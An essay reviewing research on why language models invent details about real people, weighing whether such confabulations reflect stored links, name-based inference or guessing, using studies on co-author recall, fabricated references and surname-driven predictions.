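# What Invented Details About Real People Reveal About the Links Language Models Store

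## What a language model holds about a person, and what counts as an invented detail

A large language model is a program that continues text, trained on a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. People use it to answer questions, including questions about other people. When asked for a short biography of somebody who isn't famous, it will often produce a fluent one that names an employer, a university, a co-author and perhaps a spouse. Some of these details are right, but others are false and can harm the person they describe. Researchers disagree about what such details show. They may reflect links between people and organisations that the model learned from its training text, inferences from as little as a surname, or guesses.

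Take Ana Example, who does not exist. Suppose that she has a common Portuguese surname in place of "Example", and that a model, asked who she is, writes this:

> Ana Example is a Portuguese marine biologist. She works in Lisbon for Firm X, often publishes with Rui Sample, won a national translation prize in 2014, and was born on 1 January 1980.

Suppose also that someone could read all of the training text, which outsiders can almost never do in practice. About a dozen pages in it mention Ana. Most of them call her a marine biologist, and the staff page of Firm X, an environmental consultancy, lists her. No page gives her nationality, but her name correctly suggests it. Ana has never written anything with Rui Sample. He is the regular co-author of another speaker, whose name appears beside hers in several conference programmes. The prize went to a translator who shares her name. Her birthday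 is in June, but no page mentions it.

A reader who has only the biography sees several claims in the same confident tone, and may well conclude that Ana and Rui have worked together. Whether such conclusions are ever sound depends on what the model stores about people.

### How facts about people get into the weights

During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which is a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually came next gets a slightly higher probability. Training on the sentence "Ana Example works for Firm X" only adjusts the weights in this way and doesn't save the sentence as a separate record. If the training text contains enough similar sentences, the weights shift until "Firm X"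 is a likely continuation of "Ana Example works for".

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this process under controlled conditions. They trained small models on biographies of invented people, generated from varied sentence templates. Each person had six attributes (birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer, home city). The models first learned the overall statistics, such as which employers exist and how common each one is. Their performance then plateaued for a while before they began to link particular values to particular names.

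To see when that happened, the researchers needed a baseline, which was the best score a model could get without knowing anything about any individual. If there were a hundred equally common employers, such a model could do no better than give each a probability of 1%, for an error of ln 100, or about 4.6, on the usual measure. Any model that scores better must have learned something about individuals. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. A plausible reason is that a model has to see the same person several times before the text reveals that an employer goes with a name. As soon as the models acquired links to individuals, they also began to give overconfident answers about people who were not in their training data.

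Zucchet and colleagues describe training as lossy compression, which helps explain why there is no record of Ana to look up. In models of this kind, an early layer combines the pieces of a name into one internal pattern, middle layers respond to the pattern with whatever has become associated with it, and a late layer picks out the part needed to answer the question. The model's "record" of Ana is at most a disposition to respond to her name in a certain way, and the same string of letters triggers it for anyone with that name. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, ran into this problem when they tried to turn a model's knowledge into a database. They write that language models have no built-in representation of entities, so a naive extraction produces duplicate entries and merges different things into one. They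 had to add a separate step to tell entities apart.

A dozen pages is also very little text. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a few facts appear on the web often while most appear rarely, and that models tend to make fluent errors about the rare ones with no sign of doubt. The usual explanation has been that the weights don't contain information about people who are rarely written about.

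A model may fail to answer a question about a person because its weights don't contain the fact or because the question doesn't bring it out. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage, cut off just before the fact. Then they asked about the same fact in ordinary questions. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. But it could directly answer questions on 84.6% of the encoded facts in the popular group and only 63.3% in the rare one. So much of the trouble with rare subjects, at least in strong models, is that ordinary questions fail to bring out what the weights contain. It is unclear how far this extends to Ana, who has a staff page and some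 conference programmes, because even Wikipedia's least-read pages describe subjects that some editor thought notable.

Models may also store more about people than they state. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list everything they could about 10 kinds of thing, and "person" came last for all three models compared. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, against at most 16 in any other category. Reference texts supported 81.6% of what it did state about people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model is leaving out facts it stores, possibly because of safety training. So neither an empty answer nor a full one is good evidence of how much a model stores about a person.

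### Facts as triples

Researchers usually write facts as triples of subject, relation and value, so Ana's job becomes (Ana Example, employer, Firm X). Here, a relational fact links a person to another person or to an organization, such as a spouse, co-author or employer. Ana's birth date can also be written as a triple, but it isn't relational in this sense because it links her only to a date. Much of the literature uses "relational" more broadly, for any triple.

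The triple format makes testing simple. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses a benchmark that turns a triple such as (Balach Marri, died in, Afghanistan) into a sentence, then builds rival sentences with other values, such as the false statement that he died in Iran. The model's answer is whichever sentence it gives the highest probability, so the test always yields an answer, even when the model has no relevant information.

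Triples also don't show that the links in a model have a direction. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could directly recall 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when it reversed that order. A model could name Firm X when asked about Ana but fail to name Ana when asked about Firm X.

### What makes a detail invented

A detail is confabulated when a model states something specific about a person without a reliable stored record of it. This depends on how the model produced the statement, not on whether the statement is true. The nationality in Ana's biography is true but still confabulated. If Firm X's staff page had wrongly listed her as a chemist and the model had repeated that, the detail would be false but not confabulated, because the error came from the page.

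The idea comes from work on human memory, where confabulation means the stories some patients tell, with no intent to deceive, to fill gaps in what they remember. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that a confabulation can be true, although most definitions require it to be false. He cites the imagined case of a patient who has lost access to his own biography and, when asked his age, happens to give the right number. Bernecker holds that the patient has not remembered his age, because the answer lacks the proper causal connection to an earlier representation of the fact. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, agrees that the same process can yield a true result or a false one, but he distinguishes remembering from confabulating by whether the process is reliable, and he denies that remembering requires retained information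 about the event.

In Ana's case, a reliability test might accept the detail, because a model that infers "Portuguese" from Portuguese surnames will usually be right. The causal test rejects it because no text about Ana contributed to it. The definition above follows the causal test, because the question is whether a detail reveals something the model stored about this person.

The AI literature mostly uses other definitions, and they conflict. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the common word "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods, but note that it is also commonly defined as output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Definitions of "confabulation" conflict more. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in its guidance on generative AI, uses it as a synonym for hallucination, meaning false content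 that a system presents with confidence. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for confident errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects. These last two definitions are nearly opposites, although Yarin Gal is a co-author of both papers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that names a cancer drug's target correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. By Kim and colleagues' test, that model would have the knowledge but misapply it.

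*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* comes closest to a definition by process, describing confabulation as answering without enough knowledge to support the answer.

Checking details against the record doesn't show where they came from either, and often it doesn't show whether they are true. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, audited 366 first-person anecdotes that language models had written about her own life. The record corroborated 12 and contradicted 19. Most of the others put real people, employers or places in scenes that nothing in the record supported. Renze calls these unverified rather than false, since a real event may leave no document. A language model assigned the labels, and a second and third rater disagreed considerably about the finer categories but agreed that few anecdotes were corroborated.

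### Four origins, one answer

A detail about a person can come from at least four places.

A model recalls a fact about a person when it produces the fact because the training text stated it about that person. "Marine biologist" and "Firm X" are examples.

When a model infers a detail, it produces one that fits cues about the person, such as their name, field or place, without having a stored record of it. "Portuguese" is one such detail. These cues can be strong. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), people in the EU checked what GPT-4o produced about them. Those who thought their background could be guessed from their name reported 50.3% of the details as correct, compared with 28.4% for the rest.

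A mix-up attributes to Ana a fact that is true of a namesake (the translation prize) or of someone in the same texts (the co-author). A model can write a whole biography this way, with each sentence true of some real person but no one person matching all of them. *AmbigBio*, the dataset used in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), gives an idea of the scope for such mix-ups. It contains 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 entries.

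Default answers and guesses come last. A default answer is one the model gives for almost anyone when it has nothing specific. Staufer and colleagues found models giving "+1" as a phone number and "ambidextrous" for handedness with high confidence, most clearly for names that belonged to no one. A guess can vary from one attempt to the next. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, including 1 January.

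The remaining detail, that Ana works in Lisbon, is correct, but the model could have reached the same answer in four ways. It may have recalled the city from a conference programme that prints it after her name. It may have inferred it, since a Portuguese consultant is fairly likely to work in the capital. It may have taken it from the translator, who lives there. Or it may answer "Lisbon" for almost anyone when asked in Portuguese.

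Staufer and colleagues also conclude from their audit that a correct output isn't enough to tell whether the model memorised a record, inferred the answer, pieced it together from scattered identifiers or fell back on what is common in the population. A random guess at a full date of birth is right less than once in 35,000 tries, so a correct date suggests that it was in the training data. A city is much easier to guess, so working out where the answer came from takes more than one query, such as asking again with a different name.

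### Three views

On the stored-links view, even a wrong detail about a person tends to reflect associations the model formed from texts in which that person appears, so it carries information about real connections. On the inference view, the model infers details from the name and the groups it suggests, and would produce much the same details for anyone else with the same cues. On the guessing view, most invented details reflect nothing about the person, and the model produces them because training and testing reward a specific answer over "I don't know".

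Each view fits some line of Ana's biography, so the dispute is about which origin is typical, and for what kind of person and detail. It turns on these questions:

- Does the detail change when a made-up name with the same cues replaces the real one?
- When the detail is wrong, does the wrong value come from texts that mention the person, as Rui Sample does, or from nowhere in particular, like 1 January?
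- Does the model give the same detail when asked again in other words? A scatter of answers favours guessing, but a default answer is perfectly stable and still has nothing to do with Ana.
- Does the model's internal state differ between people it met often in training and people it never met?
- Can a model combine separate documents into a true link that none of them states? If so, some details without a record behind them would deserve more weight than a guess.
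- How accurate are personal facts that a model derives from cues alone, such as a few paragraphs the person wrote?

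## The view that invented details expose stored links between people

Privacy researchers were the first to separate two ways a model can give away a personal detail. Huang, Shao and Chang called them memorization and association in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022). A model has memorized Ana Example's email address if it produces the address when given the exact words that came before it in the training text. It associates the address with Ana if it gives the address in answer to a new question containing her name, asked by someone who has never seen that text. Huang, Shao and Chang tested models on addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a collapsed American company. The models leaked some addresses through memorization but were poor at connecting an address to its owner.

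Shao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models with up to 20 billion weights, all trained on text that included the Enron emails. When the prompt was "the email address of" followed by a name, the largest model got one address right out of 3,294. When the prompt imitated an email header, it got 109 right (3.3%), but 40 of those appeared in the training text in exactly that format. The other 69 are also weak evidence of a link, because many addresses contain the owner's name and are easier to guess. Phone numbers can't be guessed this way, and the best prompt produced 25 correct numbers out of about 3,100.

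These results suggest that links between people and their details are faint. But Shao and colleagues also tested the models on facts from Wikipedia, where they did much better, and worked out which links a model is likely to form. They counted how often two terms occur near each other in the training text and gave more weight to close pairs:

score(x, y) = 1·f₁ + 0.5·f₂ + 0.25·f₃ + 0.125·f₄ + 0.05·f₅

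Here f₁ is the number of times x and y start within 10 characters of each other, and f₂ to f₅ count the pairs that start 10–20, 20–50, 50–100 and 100–200 characters apart. Suppose three conference programmes print Rui Sample's name 15 characters after the start of Ana's, and two more print it 150 characters away. Ana and Rui score 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.6. If only the staff page of Firm X, Ana's employer, puts the firm's name right next to hers, Ana and the firm score 1. By this measure, the training text ties Ana more closely to Rui, whom she has never worked with, than to her employer.

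Accuracy rose with the score, but each equal gain required multiplying the number of co-occurrences, and additional co-occurrences eventually stopped helping. Accuracy also depended on the kind of fact. At a score of around 10, a model with 6 billion weights got more than 30% of the Wikipedia facts right but less than 5% of the email addresses.

Invented details could expose stored links because a model can learn that two names go together without learning why. When someone asks it for Ana's co-author, the names most strongly tied to hers belong to people on the same programmes, panels and reference lists. The model may then state the wrong relation between two people who are in fact connected. If most false collaborators arise this way, a list of them would roughly show who is in someone's professional circle, and a journalist or an investigator could learn something from it.

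If this view is right, the wrong names a model gives for a person should come from that person's real surroundings more often than chance would predict, and more often than the wrong names it gives for a similar person with different acquaintances.

### Asking models for co-authors

Co-authorship suits this kind of test because databases record who has published with whom. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three models for the co-authors of 1,596 researchers. They expected reference lists to matter most. Every paper that cites a well-known article lists that article's authors together, so the names of highly cited researchers appear repeatedly beside their collaborators' names in a model's training data.

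The study covered ten disciplines and eight world regions. For each combination, it drew ten researchers at random from the most-cited quarter and ten from the least-cited quarter, then dropped four people who could not be found in one of its databases. Everyone had a Google Scholar profile and more than 100 citations, so even the less cited group had some standing. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B, without web search. The prompt gave the researcher's name and field and asked for their top co-authors, up to the number on their Google Scholar profile.

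To score the answers, Kalhor and Mashhadi defined a measure they call Discoverable Name Extraction, or DNE:

DNE = (real co-authors whose surname resembles one in the model's answer) ÷ (number of real co-authors)

Two surnames count as a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold, which is 0.6 in the main results to allow for accents and variant spellings. Similarity depends on how many single-letter changes it takes to turn one name into the other, and identical names score 1. One reference list contains the co-authors on each researcher's Google Scholar profile, and the other comes from OpenAlex, a much larger open database of publications.

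Suppose Ana's Google Scholar profile lists four co-authors, Pereira, Lindqvist, Okafor and Tanaka. A model asked for four names answers Moreira, Lindqvist, Smith and Rossi. Lindqvist is an exact match. Moreira differs from Pereira in two of seven letters, a similarity of 0.71, so it also counts as a match. Ana's DNE is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, only Lindqvist would count, and Ana's DNE would be 0.25.

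Suppose OpenAlex lists 60 co-authors for her, including the same four, a Smith and a Ross. Smith is a match, and so is Rossi, which is one letter away from Ross. That makes four hits. Dividing by 60 would give 0.07, but Kalhor and Mashhadi divide OpenAlex hits by the length of the shorter list to allow for the difference in coverage. Ana's DNE is therefore 4 ÷ 4, a perfect score, though the model has clearly identified only one of her co-authors.

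The average scores at the loosest and strictest thresholds were as follows.

| Model | Reference list | Highly cited (0.6) | Less cited (0.6) | Highly cited (0.9) | Less cited (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | OpenAlex | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | OpenAlex | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | OpenAlex | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Google Scholar | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
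| Mixtral 8x7B | Google Scholar | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Google Scholar | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Highly cited researchers scored higher in every row and at both thresholds, as the stored-links view predicts. Strict matching cut their scores by about half to four fifths, and those of less cited researchers by two thirds or more. For DeepSeek R1 against OpenAlex, highly cited researchers scored twice as high as less cited ones under loose matching and three times as high under strict matching. That would make sense if loose matching adds accidental hits for everybody, since those hits make up a larger share of a low score.

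Some of the hits may be accidents, which are more likely with longer lists of co-authors. The OpenAlex lists average 172 co-authors and the Google Scholar lists 15, and the two overlap very little. If, for illustration, any two surnames had a 1 in 200 chance of being similar enough to count, a made-up surname would match something on a list of 15 about 7% of the time and on a list of 172 about 58% of the time. This may largely explain why the scores against OpenAlex are so much higher.

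Chance matches could also explain some of the gap between the two groups. Highly cited researchers tend to have more co-authors, so a random name is more likely to resemble one of them. Kalhor and Mashhadi report no chance baseline, though one would have been easy to add, for example by scoring the names a model gave for one researcher against the co-authors of another in the same field and region. They say that random names would produce a similarity of about 0.5, but that figure applies to one pair of names, not to one name compared with a list of 172.

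The exceptions are also hard to interpret without a baseline. The gap between highly cited and less cited researchers was no longer significant in clinical medicine for DeepSeek R1, or in North Africa for Mixtral, when Google Scholar was the reference. Kalhor and Mashhadi take this as a sign of fairer representation, but it could equally mean that the models did little better than chance for both groups.

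Before scoring, they removed refusals and answers they call ungrounded, meaning lists that the databases did not support. In most of their examples, the answer includes a statement that the names are made up, so removing these is reasonable, but it will tend to raise the average score. They also did not separate researchers who share a name, so some of the co-authors counted as wrong may be the right co-authors of a namesake.

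The larger gap is that DNE measures how many true co-authors a model produces and leaves out the names it gets wrong. So the study offers decent evidence that models learn relational facts better when the training text repeats them, but no evidence about whether a false co-author tends to be someone from the researcher's circle.

### Whether wrong names come from the same circle

The closest test of this view started with papers instead of people. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. The error rate was the share of names across the true and generated author lists that appeared on only one of the two. For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% for every model. For the most-cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for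 Claude.

The prompt required a list of names and gave the models no way to decline, so these figures overstate how often a chatbot would name a false author when it wasn't forced to answer. But they show what models do when they have to give names. Even for papers with a single author, the models gave 2.5 names on average, and 2.3 of them were wrong.

Zhong and colleagues then turned the task into a multiple-choice test for GPT-4o, with the true author list and three false ones from the same field. Even for the least-cited papers, where it could name almost nobody unprompted, GPT-4o scored 79% on a scale where 0% is blind guessing and 100% is perfect. They made the test harder in two ways:

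- In one version, each false list differed from the true one by a single name. GPT-4o did about as well as before.
- In the other, the false lists contained a real collaborator of the paper's first author who had not worked on that paper. GPT-4o did worse, though still far better than chance.

A real collaborator therefore seems to be a more convincing wrong answer than some other researcher. This is the best evidence so far for the stored-links view of errors, since it suggests that the model links the first author to people who did not co-write the paper. But a collaborator is also likely to share the first author's country, language and specialty, and GPT-4o could have been responding to those cues. Only a test that holds the name cues fixed can separate the two explanations. *Can LLMs Predict Academic Collaboration?* (2026) offers slight evidence against the role of names, reporting that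 adding ethnicity, as guessed from names, did not improve predictions of who would write together. But that result concerns real collaborations, and a model may rely on a cue that doesn't help. Choosing from a list is also easier than producing a name, so the names a model makes up unprompted may not show the same pattern.

The results of *Citing Less Critically* (2026) point the other way. The study built a network of 2.1 million researchers, linking any two who had published together between 2015 and 2024. It then hid references in papers, had models fill the gaps, and counted the steps in the network from the citing author to the chosen work's author. Every model picked works by more distant people than the human authors had. Only 0.5% to 1.6% of each model's choices were by the citing author or a co-author, well below the human rate, and self-citations almost disappeared.

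If models readily drew on an author's circle, this ought to show up here. The evidence is indirect, however, because the models were asked for a suitable reference, not about the text's author. A model that never connected the passage with its author would not be expected to favour that author's colleagues.

A simple, direct test would be to collect the wrong co-authors that a model gives for a few hundred researchers and count how many steps each lies from the researcher in a network like this one. The baseline would be the same count for wrong names that the model gave for other people in the same field and country. No published study seems to have done this, so the claim that a false collaborator such as Rui Sample probably comes from Ana's surroundings remains a plausible guess.

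### Invented meetings between historical figures

Co-author networks are only a proxy for what a model has read. Searching the training text itself is better, and Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) did this for several kinds of error in *HALOGEN*. They tested 14 models on 10,923 prompts across nine tasks. For one task, they took 400 well-known people, formed 1,500 pairs whose lifetimes did not overlap, and asked each model about the pair's "famous meeting". One pair was Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born.

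Alpaca 7B went along with the false premise in 87% of cases, Mistral 7B in 68%, OLMo 7B in 66%, GPT-3.5 in 4% and GPT-4 in almost none. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of human readers on 83 of the 100 answers they checked. The models tested are all several generations old, so the rates matter less now than what the researchers did next.

Ravichander and colleagues took 100 invented meetings from each of three models (OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B) and searched training text for documents that mention both people, which might have suggested a link between them. They also checked whether each person's dates of birth and death appeared in the same document as the name, since those dates could have been used to rule out the meeting. For all three models, the two names rarely occurred in the same document. The researchers conclude that the invented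 meetings are unlikely to have any basis in the training text.

A model will describe a relation between two people whom its training text hardly ever mentions together. This seriously challenges the idea that an invented link is a trace of a real one. The challenge is limited, though, because the question supplied both names, and the view is about names that a model produces on its own. If an investigator asks whether Ana has worked with Rui and the model answers yes, that answer may owe more to the question than to anything the model stores. The evidence is also limited because OLMo is the only model tested whose training text is public. For the two Llama models, the researchers searched C4, a large public collection of web pages, as a substitute.

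In a second task, the researchers asked models whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. No senator had done both, but the models often named one anyway. The researchers examined 500 of these errors and found that the senators' correct colleges were commonly present in the training text. So a false detail doesn't show that the correct one was missing from that text. This agrees with Calderon and colleagues' finding that models fail to produce some facts they have encoded.

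The pattern that the stored-links view predicts did appear in the same study, but for software. Models that write Python code sometimes import packages that don't exist in the official index. The model produces these names itself, and many of them appeared in training text (28 of 73 for OLMo and 21 of 29 for Llama 3 70B). Some were files in somebody's own project, some were parts of another package, and others were packages listed under a different name in the index. In each case the model gave a real name the wrong role, much as Ana's biography wrongly lists Rui Sample, a real speaker on her programmes, as a co-author. But some of the invented names, such as "container" and "my_class", are so generic that a search of billions of pages would find them whether or not the model had learned them there.

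### Real authors on papers that don't exist

Invented references offer a larger sample of names that models have chosen freely. Reviewing earlier work in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) notes that these references often pair a real researcher with a title nobody wrote. He had ten models produce 69,557 references and looked them up in three databases. About 29,000 failed the check, and he sorted these by how closely they resembled the nearest real record, based mostly on the words in the title. About 58% fell just short of a match, 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles, 5% loosely resembled a real record and 6% resembled none.

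Naser concludes that models mostly distort real works and seldom invent from nothing. If so, a false reference is usually close to a real one, as the stored-links view would suggest for papers. But the largest group seems to consist mainly of correct references that his matching missed. When he had a model with web search check 75 references from that group, 71 turned out to be real. Among the rest, about three quarters looked like corrupted real titles. That is still a lot, but a title made up from the usual vocabulary of a busy field can resemble a real one by accident, and as with co-authors, it would help to know how often this happens.

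*LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), is about the people these references credit. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four repositories. Some references always fail to match any record, because of typos or gaps in the databases, so they took the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and attributed the later excess to language models. They estimate that there are about 147,000 non-existent references in the four repositories' papers for 2025 alone.

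For papers on the preprint server arXiv, the author names in these references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match any existing researcher. The researchers they did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in real references from the same month and field, and were somewhat more likely to have male names.

This fits the results on co-authors, in that a model produces the names it has seen most often. Such a name mainly shows that its owner is prominent in the field. If a model credits a famous marine biologist with a nonexistent paper on coral, it has probably linked the person to the subject, but that is little evidence about the person's colleagues. The skew may also come from people leaving these references in their papers, since they may be less suspicious of a fake reference when they recognise the name.

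The results about whole teams fit the stored-links view less well. The invented references listed smaller teams than real ones do. In many sciences the senior researcher's name goes last, and this pattern was 12 percentage points weaker in the invented references. If the models were copying real author lists onto false titles, they would probably keep the usual order. Its partial loss suggests that they assembled at least some of these lists from separate names.

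The matching procedure limits what can be concluded from this. To avoid confusing people who share a name, Zhao and colleagues linked a name to a researcher only if the citing paper was close in subject to that researcher's earlier work. The credited authors were therefore bound to work on related topics, so that overlap isn't a finding about the models. The team comparisons cover size and seniority, but not whether people credited together on a false paper had ever written a real one together. This could be checked, since the references and publication records both exist, and doing so would test the stored-links view on names that no user had suggested.

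## The view that invented details follow names and group patterns

A model can call Ana Example Portuguese without having read anything about her, because most people with surnames like hers are Portuguese. On the inference view, models infer most of the details they add about little-known people this way, from patterns in groups such as people with a certain surname, marine biologists or consultancy staff. The cues can also come from a text the person wrote. A detail is then right if the person fits the pattern and wrong otherwise. The model needs no stored link to the person in either case, so the detail is not evidence of one.

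Researchers saw this in some of the first tests of what language models know. One benchmark from 2019 asked models to fill in blanks such as a person's native language, and its designers took correct answers as a sign of stored facts. But in *E-BERT* (2019), Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze showed that BERT, an early model from Google, often seemed to rely on the person's name. It correctly gave French for an actor with a French-sounding name, but wrongly gave Italian for another French actor with an Italian-sounding surname. Poerner and colleagues then asked BERT in which languages each part of a person's name is common, and deleted every question whose right answer was among its top three replies. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

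In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), Saynova, Hagström and colleagues found the same weakness in a later set of 1,209 facts. Other researchers had chosen these facts because the model GPT-2 XL completes them correctly, and had used them to work out where a model stores facts. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the answers (42%) probably rest on surface cues such as the form of a name. In their example, a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has learned about the author or because her name sounds Swedish.

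Both counts show only that the cue would have been enough to produce the answer. A model may well have stored a person's native language even when the person's name also indicates it.

### What a name gives away

Inoshita (2026), in *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, gave language models only a personal name and had them choose among 99 nationalities. The language models did better than six smaller models that Inoshita trained for the task. When they picked the wrong country, it tended to be in the right region, such as Japan for a Korean person, and errors like this make a false biography hard to spot.

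Names are still an unreliable guide to nationality. "Lee" is common in Korea, China, Vietnam and English-speaking countries, and people move abroad or marry across borders. Inoshita cites a test in which a commercial name classifier got 19.5% of nationalities and 12.6% of continents wrong. That accuracy is enough to give a model a high score, but it is a poor basis for a claim about one person.

Most prompts contain several cues, and Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, treat their combined effect as a sum. They measure association strength between a phrase s in the prompt and a phrase o in the answer as

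Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o appears, given s) ÷ P(o appears) ]

If a model writes "Portuguese" in 2% of all short biographies but in 60% of those for people with Ana's surname, then Ψ for that surname and "Portuguese" is ln 30, or about 3.4. If the cues act independently, the log-probability of a detail is the log of its overall frequency plus the Ψ of every cue in the prompt. When two details are equally common overall, the model is more likely to write the one with the larger total Ψ, whether or not it is true.

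In one example from Sun and colleagues, the model OLMo-7B had to name a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". It answered Elton John, who was not born there. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, a film with songs by Elton John, made this answer more likely. The researchers found matching associations in the model's training text.

In this sum, a surname, a profession and a full name are all cues. According to the inference view, a little-known person's full name adds almost nothing to what its parts and the rest of the prompt already contribute.

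### An experiment with invented surnames

That claim is easier to test when researchers set how strongly surnames predict attributes. The invented people in Zucchet and colleagues' study were unsuitable for this because their names were unrelated to their attributes. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) linked surnames to attributes and varied the strength of the link.

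The researchers generated 20,000 people, each with a first name, a middle name, a surname and six attributes (date of birth, birth city, university, subject, employer and employer's city). They also assigned attribute values to surnames. With probability ρ, a person received the value assigned to their surname, and otherwise a value drawn at random from all possible ones. At ρ = 0, surnames don't predict attributes, while at ρ = 0.9 nearly everyone with the surname Sample was born in the same city. They trained the models on texts about 10,000 of these people, with 50 wordings for each person.

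Now take a model that has learned the surname rule but has never met the person in question. If there are K equally likely values, its best answer is the one that goes with the surname. The answer is right with probability ρ because the person follows the rule. In the remaining cases it is right with probability 1/K, because the random draw happened to produce the same value:

P(right) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

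With 100 possible cities, this gives the following figures.

| ρ | Right about a person the model has never met | How much a right answer raises the odds that the model stored the fact | People who break the surname rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | × 100 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | × 1.98 | 49.5% |
| 0.9 | 90.1% | × 1.11 | 9.9% |

The third column assumes that a model always answers correctly when it has stored the fact, so the factor is 1 divided by the chance of answering correctly without having stored it. When surnames carry no information about the answer, one correct answer is strong evidence of storage. At ρ = 0.9 it is almost no evidence, and a model could score 90% on people about whom it has stored no facts.

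A model that knows only the rule gets everyone who breaks it wrong, so its accuracy on those people shows whether it has learned more than the rule. If a model scores 95% on the people in its training text at ρ = 0.9, the rule accounts for 90.1 points, and the other 4.9 must come from the 9.9% who break it. The model has therefore learned roughly half of those people individually. The score doesn't show whether it stored anything about anyone else.

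The models relied on the rule. When Wang and colleagues asked about people not in the training text, the models gave the surname's value more often as ρ rose.

Wang and colleagues then tested five methods for detecting made-up answers. Three measure how improbable or spread out the model's predictions are, one uses its attention scores, and one is a simple classifier trained on its internal activations. The team took 2,000 people from the training text and created strangers by changing their middle names. The model gave a birthplace for each person, and the methods tried to pick out the made-up answers. Some worked well at ρ = 0, but most were no longer useful at ρ = 0.9. The result was the same when the team trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion weights, on the invented biographies. A strong surname rule makes the answer about a stranger about as probable as the answer about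 a familiar person, which leaves the methods little difference to detect.

Developers often train models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, and this also worked less well as ρ rose. The models declined fewer questions about 5,000 unfamiliar people and answered fewer correctly about 5,000 familiar ones. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from refusals rather than wrong answers. So the models were mistaking some unfamiliar people for familiar ones, and some familiar people for unfamiliar ones. Models with a billion weights did no better than models with 100 million. Training models to refuse questions about one attribute didn't teach them to refuse questions about the others.

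Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for kernel regression, a much simpler kind of learner. In their model, some regions of the data have a dominant label that 99% of the points share, while elsewhere each label is equally likely. A learner that fits its training data and still predicts new points well will give the dominant label with high confidence, even for points it has never seen. A learner that memorized each point separately could tell old points from new ones, but it would predict almost nothing about the new ones. The proof extends to neural networks only in an idealized limit of very large width, so it helps explain how real language models behave but does not guarantee that they behave this way.

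The experiment is most convincing for details that names predict. A surname strongly predicts nationality and native language, perhaps with a ρ as high as 0.8, but it predicts an employer much less well and a spouse or co-author hardly at all. For these relational facts, the cues would have to come from elsewhere, such as the person's profession or institution.

### Confident errors in large models

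Nobody can set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues used co-occurrence in Wikipedia as a substitute. They put questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers took the commonest answer. They then picked out the names and terms in the question and the answer and calculated

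J = (articles that mention both) ÷ (articles that mention at least one)

The researchers sorted the answers into five groups by this overlap. When the overlap was higher, the models rated their own confidence higher and repeated the same answer more often. On the two smaller models, where the researchers could run all five detection methods, every method did worse as the overlap rose. Most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest overlap.

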